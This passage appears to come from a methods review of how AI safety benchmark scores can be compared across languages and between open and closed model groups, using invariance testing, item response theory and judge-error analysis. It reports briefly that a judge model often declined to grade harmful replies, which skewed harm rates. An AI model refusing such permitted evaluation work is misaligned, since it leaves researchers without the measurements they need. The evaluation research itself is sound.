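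The reversal must come from something that affects the two families differently. Qwen and Gemma may really behave differently in the two languages, or the English scenarios may happen to test something that Qwen does well and Gemma does badly. An auditor that puts less pressure on models in Norwegian can't explain the reversal if it raises both families' Norwegian scores equally.

The judge is another possible explanation because it is itself a Qwen3.5 model. It may score replies more highly when they resemble its own, and this bias may be stronger in English. Gautam and colleagues tested judges of different sizes, and the one of this size missed about 10 per cent of the failures that GPT-5 rated as serious. But that test used only Norwegian scenarios and compared one model with another, so it doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate in both languages or for both families. Rescoring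 the stored conversations with a judge from a third developer would be a simple way to find out.

### Item difficulty and discrimination across languages

The most detailed evidence about structure comes from capability benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues used MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and also gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. They fitted IRT models to each language separately and compared the results. If translation does not change an item's properties, the hardest and most discriminating items in English should also be the hardest and most discriminating in Thai.

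They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every language ranks the items identically. If the rankings are unrelated, W averages 1 divided by the number of languages, which is 0.09 for MGSM and 0.14 for MMLU.

| Item property | W on MGSM | W on MMLU (range over six subject areas) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.544 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Guessing (chance that a very weak model passes) | 0.408 | 0.365 to 0.547 |
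| Discrimination | 0.185 | 0.134 to 0.319 |

Because W depends on the number of languages, the average correlation between two languages is easier to interpret:

average correlation = (languages × W − 1) / (languages − 1)

On MGSM, this gives 0.50 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Dhar and colleagues also tested whether similar languages were inflating the agreement on difficulty by removing all the Indo-European ones. W rose slightly on MGSM, from 0.544 to 0.560, and they concluded that there was no inflation. But with only five languages left, the same formula converts a W of 0.560 to an average correlation of 0.45, down from 0.50. The average correlation also fell on MMLU, from 0.52 to 0.41, so languages from different families do seem to agree less on difficulty.

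Estimation error explains little of the disagreement between languages on discrimination. In the split-half check, MGSM discriminations correlated at 0.61 within a language. Correcting for this error would raise the average correlation between languages only from 0.10 to about 0.14.

Metric invariance for individual items requires each item's discrimination to be equal across languages. If all discriminations doubled in one language, the analyst could attribute the change to a wider spread of ability, and the items would keep their ranking by discrimination. The ranking of the MGSM items changes between languages, which suggests that metric invariance fails for them individually. For example, the correlation between their English and Japanese discriminations was slightly negative (−0.07).

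It may still hold for the benchmark as a whole, because a benchmark's loading depends on the average discrimination of its items. Within a language, the MGSM discriminations have a standard deviation of about 0.58. If each language's 250 values were drawn at random from the same distribution, the averages for two languages would typically differ by only about 0.05. With 20 items, they would typically differ by about 0.18. Unstable discriminations are therefore a bigger problem for short tests, and for studies that select a few informative items in English and reuse them in translation.

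It is also unclear how much of the instability comes from language. Rewording a problem in English might change its discrimination too, and the study doesn't include English rewordings for comparison.

### What the anchors can and can't show

Dhar and colleagues also tested item difficulty for differential item functioning (DIF) against English. As anchors, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. On MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test.

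| | MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items with significant DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range over languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average shift in difficulty (log-odds) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Swahili has the highest rate on MMLU, at 69 per cent, and the other five languages average 24 per cent. On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu tie for the highest rate.

These percentages leave out the anchors, which are the most stable quarter of the items and were chosen from the data under test. If none of the MGSM anchors has DIF, the rate for the whole benchmark is 36 per cent instead of 48.

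The selection also favours very easy and very hard items, because their ranks tend to be stable. A small change in difficulty can move an item in the middle of the ranking a long way in either direction, while an item at the top can only move down. But the difficulty of these extreme items is hard to estimate, because nearly every model gets the same result on them. If the anchors' average shift is wrong by 0.3 log-odds, the estimated shift of every tested item is wrong by the same amount.

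As in comparisons of model families, the test can't detect a shift that all items share. If translation into Telugu made every problem harder by the same amount, the result would look like lower ability in Telugu. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability belongs to particular items and is not inherent to a language. The test does show large differences between items, but it can't rule out an effect on the whole language, because the correction removes any such effect in advance.

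The test also assumes that all items discriminate equally, which their other results contradict. If translation changes an item's discrimination, it may also change the item's pass rate, and the one-parameter model will treat this as a change in difficulty. Some of the apparent difficulty DIF may therefore be non-uniform DIF.

Splitting the models in half, as Zheng and Yang did, would keep stability that arose by chance in one sample from influencing the test. Anchors made up only of numbers and symbols need no translation, so they could help reveal a shared shift.

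Despite so much DIF, the ranking of models within each language changed little. When the researchers used one language's difficulty estimates to choose half of the items, scores on that half ranked new models in another language much as the full test did. The median rank correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. These results don't show that a model's Swahili score can be compared with its English score, because that comparison depends on the shared shift, which the method can't detect.

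### A structural test for safety

Dhar and colleagues know of no systematic work on measurement invariance across languages for language-model benchmarks. The three safety studies described here report averages and do not compare loadings. Only the prompt sets of Akinode and colleagues allow a comparison of intercepts, and that comparison is informal.

Bonás and colleagues released labelled responses that could support a first attempt. An analyst could combine their 11 ethical categories of scenarios into four groups and treat the groups as indicators in English and Hindi. Using the neutral prompt would avoid rates near zero. Thirty models are too few for the paired factor model, but enough to check whether the correlations between the groups are roughly similar in the two languages. Resampling the models would give intervals for this comparison.

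A study designed to compare languages should measure comprehension separately, for example with harmless questions in each language that have one short correct answer. The analysis can then include comprehension as a separate factor from strictness. The study should also run the whole suite in a second English wording. If loadings differ as much between the two English versions as between English and Swahili, the cause is sensitivity to wording in general.

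Researchers need to check the judge in every language, including English, with enough human labels to estimate its error rates. If the judge detects about 80 per cent of harmful replies, estimating that rate to within 8 percentage points takes about 100 replies that people have labelled harmful. If only a fifth of replies are harmful, people would have to label about 500 replies in each language to find that many.

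## Using and reporting scores when invariance fails

A failed invariance test rules out some comparisons but not others, depending on which step failed. With language models, the groups are often too small for the test to give a clear result, so the table begins with that case.

| Result of the tests | What analysts can publish | What they can't claim |
|---|---|---|
| Too few models to tell | Scores on each benchmark, labelled as untested for invariance | That the benchmarks work alike in both groups |
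| Configural invariance fails | A separate profile for each group | Any difference in a shared trait |
| Configural holds, metric fails | Trait rankings within each group | That an effect on the trait is larger in one group |
| Metric holds, scalar fails | Slopes and changes, compared across groups | That one group has a higher average trait |
| Partial invariance | The trait gap under each defensible set of anchors | A single trait gap, unless the anchors agree |
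| Scalar holds | Average trait levels | That one model outranks another with a similar score |

A profile lists each benchmark's results separately, with no total. If HarmBench reflects strictness among chat models and inability to help among base models, the profile can show both groups' HarmBench scores, but it shouldn't label them strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate abilities whenever benchmarks diverge, even within a single group.

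Metric invariance without scalar invariance still allows comparisons of change. Suppose new safety training raises models' average score from 70 to 80 in English and from 60 to 65 in Swahili, and the loading is 10 points in both languages. The intercept cancels out of each gain:

gain in score = loading × gain in trait

The training therefore raised strictness by one unit in English and half a unit in Swahili. The 10-point gap before training could still come from a difference in the trait, the intercepts or both. The calculation assumes that training did not change the intercepts, which would be false if the developer had trained on prompts resembling the benchmark. The invariance test should therefore compare models before and after training as well as across the two languages.

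With partial invariance, the estimated trait gap depends on the choice of anchors. In the earlier example, the same scores gave a gap of either 0.2 or 1.2. If every defensible set of anchors puts the same group ahead, analysts can report the direction of the gap with more confidence than its size.

The comparison of English with African languages shows both outcomes. If the score is the rate of harmful replies, which language group looks safer would depend on which prompt set is the anchor. Refusals were less common in the African languages on all three prompt sets, so the direction of that difference doesn't depend on the anchor.

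### Dropping the items that differ

A seemingly simpler option is to remove the prompts that behave differently. Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful prompts in English and Swahili, and 20 of them are requests for help intimidating voters.

| Prompts | Refused in English | Refused in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| 80 on other topics | 90% | 90% |
| 20 on intimidating voters | 90% | 40% |
| All 100 | 90% | 80% |

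A DIF test that matches models on the other 80 prompts will flag these 20. If they are dropped, the benchmark shows no gap between the languages, although Swahili speakers can still get help intimidating voters. Keeping the prompts but letting their difficulties differ between languages has the same effect on the estimated trait gap, because those prompts no longer contribute to it.

How researchers should handle the flagged prompts depends on the cause. If a mistranslation made the Swahili requests sound harmless, they should correct the translation and run the test again. If the judge misread the replies, they can rescore them. If neither repair is possible, it makes sense to drop the prompt. But if the models actually help more readily in Swahili, the 20 prompts reveal a real difference in safety, which the benchmark is meant to detect. Researchers should then publish the results for those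 prompts separately, next to the score on the other 80. When the cause is unknown, they can publish the total score with and without the flagged prompts.

People may also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue that when demographic groups systematically rate the same scenario differently, the disagreement is "signal, not noise". It shows whose values a benchmark favours, and removing the disputed scenarios would hide that.

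### Ranking two single models

Leaderboard readers often want to compare two particular models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies, published scores for one model per company on HELM AIR, a benchmark based on risks named in regulations and company policies. Alibaba's open model Qwen3 235B scored 0.79 and Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. Even if scalar invariance held between open and closed models, that would not be enough to show that Qwen3 has more of the trait the benchmark is meant to measure.

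Sočan derives the expected trait of an individual with a given total score. In terms of a suite's average score, the formula is

expected trait = (1 − omega) × group's mean trait + omega × (score − average intercept) / average loading

Scalar invariance makes the intercepts and loadings equal across groups, but not the mean traits or omega, the measure of reliability introduced earlier.

Suppose a suite has an average intercept of 75 and an average loading of 10. The trait has a mean of zero for open models and one for closed models, with a standard deviation of one in both groups. Each row of the table compares two models with the same score.

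| Omega (open / closed) | Score of both models | Expected trait, open model | Expected trait, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.8 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 / 0.8 | 95 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 / 0.7 | 80 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 / 0.7 | 95 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

A score of 80 is above the open models' average of 75 and below the closed models' average of 85, so random error is more likely to have raised an open model's score of 80 and lowered a closed model's. With an omega of 0.8 in both groups, an open model would need 82.5 points to match the expected trait of a closed model with 80. When the omegas differ, the open model can have the higher expected trait at the same score, as it does at 95.

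Sočan tentatively treats a difference below 0.2 standard deviations as negligible. In his calculations, the difference never exceeded that limit when the omegas were 0.7 to 0.9 and equal in both groups, and the group means were up to half a standard deviation apart. The means of open and closed models may be more than half a standard deviation apart, judging by their HarmBench pass rates.

More benchmarks of the same trait would reduce the problem. If each has a loading of 10 points and independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, then

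omega = number of benchmarks / (number of benchmarks + 1)

Four benchmarks give an omega of 0.8, and dropping one for non-invariance lowers it to 0.75. Reaching 0.95 would take 19 benchmarks. Rerunning the same four would help less than adding new ones, because part of the error is specific to each benchmark and would recur.

Even within a group, a small lead is weak evidence that a model is stricter. With an omega of 0.8 and normally distributed traits and errors, a model that leads another from its own group by 5 points has about a 74 per cent chance of being stricter. If the leader is open and the other model is closed, with the group means in the table, the chance falls to 62 per cent. Applying this to Qwen3 and Gemini would require the group means and omegas for HELM AIR. The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty, since it can reverse the order of nearly tied families on capability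 benchmarks.

Publishers shouldn't build the group mean into the ranking. That would place a closed model above an open one that had given identical answers, and the open model's developer could fairly object to being marked down because of how other companies' models scored. It is better to leave the scores as they are and mark close pairs from different groups as unresolved.

### When the score is an index of outcomes

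A serious objection to this whole approach is that a safety score may not be meant to measure a trait. It may instead be an index, a sum of outcomes chosen because they matter. A consumer price index, for example, combines the prices of rent and bread without assuming that a single hidden cause drives both.

The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* can be read this way. It averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One measures how useful a model is for virology questions that could serve good or harmful ends, another how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions, and another how often it takes harmful actions in text adventure games. The average could be useful even if the six results were unrelated to one another.

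On this view, a failure of invariance need not be a defect. Someone who receives harmful instructions in Swahili is no better off if the model gave them because it misunderstood the prompt rather than because its safety training was weak. But the argument applies only to causes that affect real users. A judge's mistake changes the score but not the reply, and people who write their own prompts in Swahili are not affected by translation errors in the benchmark.

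Sühr and colleagues also accept using leaderboards to rank models. They cite image recognition research in which models' accuracy changed on newly collected versions of a test but their order did not. They add that such rankings are stable only when all the models were trained on the same data. This is rarely true across model families, so there is less reason to expect a ranking across families to hold on other tests.

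The objection is right about claims that concern only the results on a fixed test. Other common claims go further:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Family A gave fewer harmful replies than family B on this test | The same prompts and settings, and a judge that is equally accurate for both |
| Family A's users will receive fewer harmful replies | Also prompts that represent what users ask |
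| Family A's models are stricter | Scalar invariance, or partial invariance with anchors that agree |
| This model from A is stricter than that one from B | Also similar group means and omegas, or a lead large enough to outweigh the differences |

A trait claim would have to be withdrawn if another benchmark of the same kind gave the opposite result, but an outcome claim would not. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 on HarmBench's ordinary requests, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 0.849. When the requests included automatically generated jailbreak text, the order reversed, with Claude 3 Haiku at 0.625 and GPT-4o mini at 0.765. Both results stand as outcomes, but neither is enough to call one model safer in general.

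Estimating how often models fail in actual use requires information about what people ask. In the Swahili example, models failed to refuse 60 per cent of the prompts about intimidating voters and 10 per cent of the others. If voter intimidation makes up 1 per cent of harmful requests, the overall failure rate is 10.5 per cent. If it makes up half of them before an election, the rate is 35 per cent. Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting benchmark results for how common each type of request is, and calculate that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

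Grades can hide differences in safety between languages. MLCommons, an industry association, publishes grades in English and French for AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 types of hazard. A model is "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating replies as a reference system. Suppose models are graded against a separate reference rate in each language, 2 per cent in English and 6 per cent in French. A model with those same rates would be "Good" in both, although French-speaking users would receive violating replies three times as often. Grading against a reference helps compare developers because it adjusts for difficulties that all models share in French, but French-speaking users also need to know the rate itself.

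An index also needs a reason for its weights, because any combined score "encodes a substantive choice", as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put it. Publishers can at least show how much the weights affect the ranking. Qwen3 beat Gemini in three of HELM AIR's four risk categories and lost on system and operational risks by 0.61 to 0.64. With the remaining weight split equally among the other three categories, Gemini would come first only if system and operational risks counted for about three quarters of the total. Moderate changes in the weights would therefore not change this ranking, though that doesn't settle what the ranking implies about strictness.

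Evaluators can also explicitly limit their claims. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages. The institutes caution that the results show differences in output between languages, not whether either model is safe or fit for release.

### What HELM Safety would have to report

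HELM Safety is a useful test case because people still use it to compare developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses it as one of 37 indicators for grading nine companies, some of which release open models and some closed ones.

Kaiyom and colleagues clearly document their suite's method. They measure accuracy on BBQ, which is multiple-choice, and use two language models to judge replies on the other four benchmarks. They also state that the suite can't show that a model is safe because it doesn't cover all risks.

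This is better than usual practice. Yu and colleagues found that only 34 per cent of safety benchmarks specify the risks they leave out, and 38 per cent base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. While 94 per cent acknowledge uncertainty, most do so through disclaimers. They also criticise AIR 2024, the benchmark behind HELM AIR, for publishing refusal rates without confidence intervals.

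HELM Safety's documentation supports claims about results on its five benchmarks. Claims about groups of models would need more:

| Needed for comparisons across groups | What the documentation provides |
|---|---|
| Whether the mean is an index or a trait measure, and why the weights are equal | Benchmarks chosen to cover different risks, equally weighted |
| Each model's developer, access type and parent model | Developer and model version |
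| Separate scores for behaviours that diverge, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in XSTest | One main score per benchmark |
| The judges' error rates against human labels, for each group | How often candidate judges returned a usable score |
| Loadings and intercepts for each group, with intervals | Not reported |
| The trait gap under different anchors | Not reported |
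| Group means and omegas, for comparing single models | Not reported |

Judge errors need particular attention because they can depend on the model under test. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, it graded only 72.8 per cent of the HarmBench replies from DBRX, an open model, and often declined to grade harmful text. Skipping harmful replies makes the worst models look better than they are. If a model gives 40 harmful replies to 100 prompts and the judge skips 20 of those, the measured harm rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent instead of 40.

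Kaiyom and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing as judges GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which scored at least 99.8 per cent of the same replies. Those scores aren't necessarily correct, though. Both judges are also among the 24 models in the first ranking, so they may favour replies that resemble their own. Comparing their scores with human labels for a sample of replies from each developer's models would show whether they do.

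Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* and *SimpleSafetyTests* pages already provide some of the data for a factor analysis, with prompt-level results for 81 models from HELM Safety. BBQ is better left out of the refusal factor because its results track reasoning more than refusal in Ai2's analysis. HELM Safety's other four benchmarks could serve as indicators of refusal strictness, which would require estimating 12 parameters per group. An even split between open and closed models would leave about 40 models in each group, or just over three per parameter. Stanford AIMS lists XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models well, so their loadings would be hard to compare. HELM's maintainers would probably need harder prompts as well as more models to test metric and scalar invariance, but they could provide the items in the first three rows of the table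 with the data they have.
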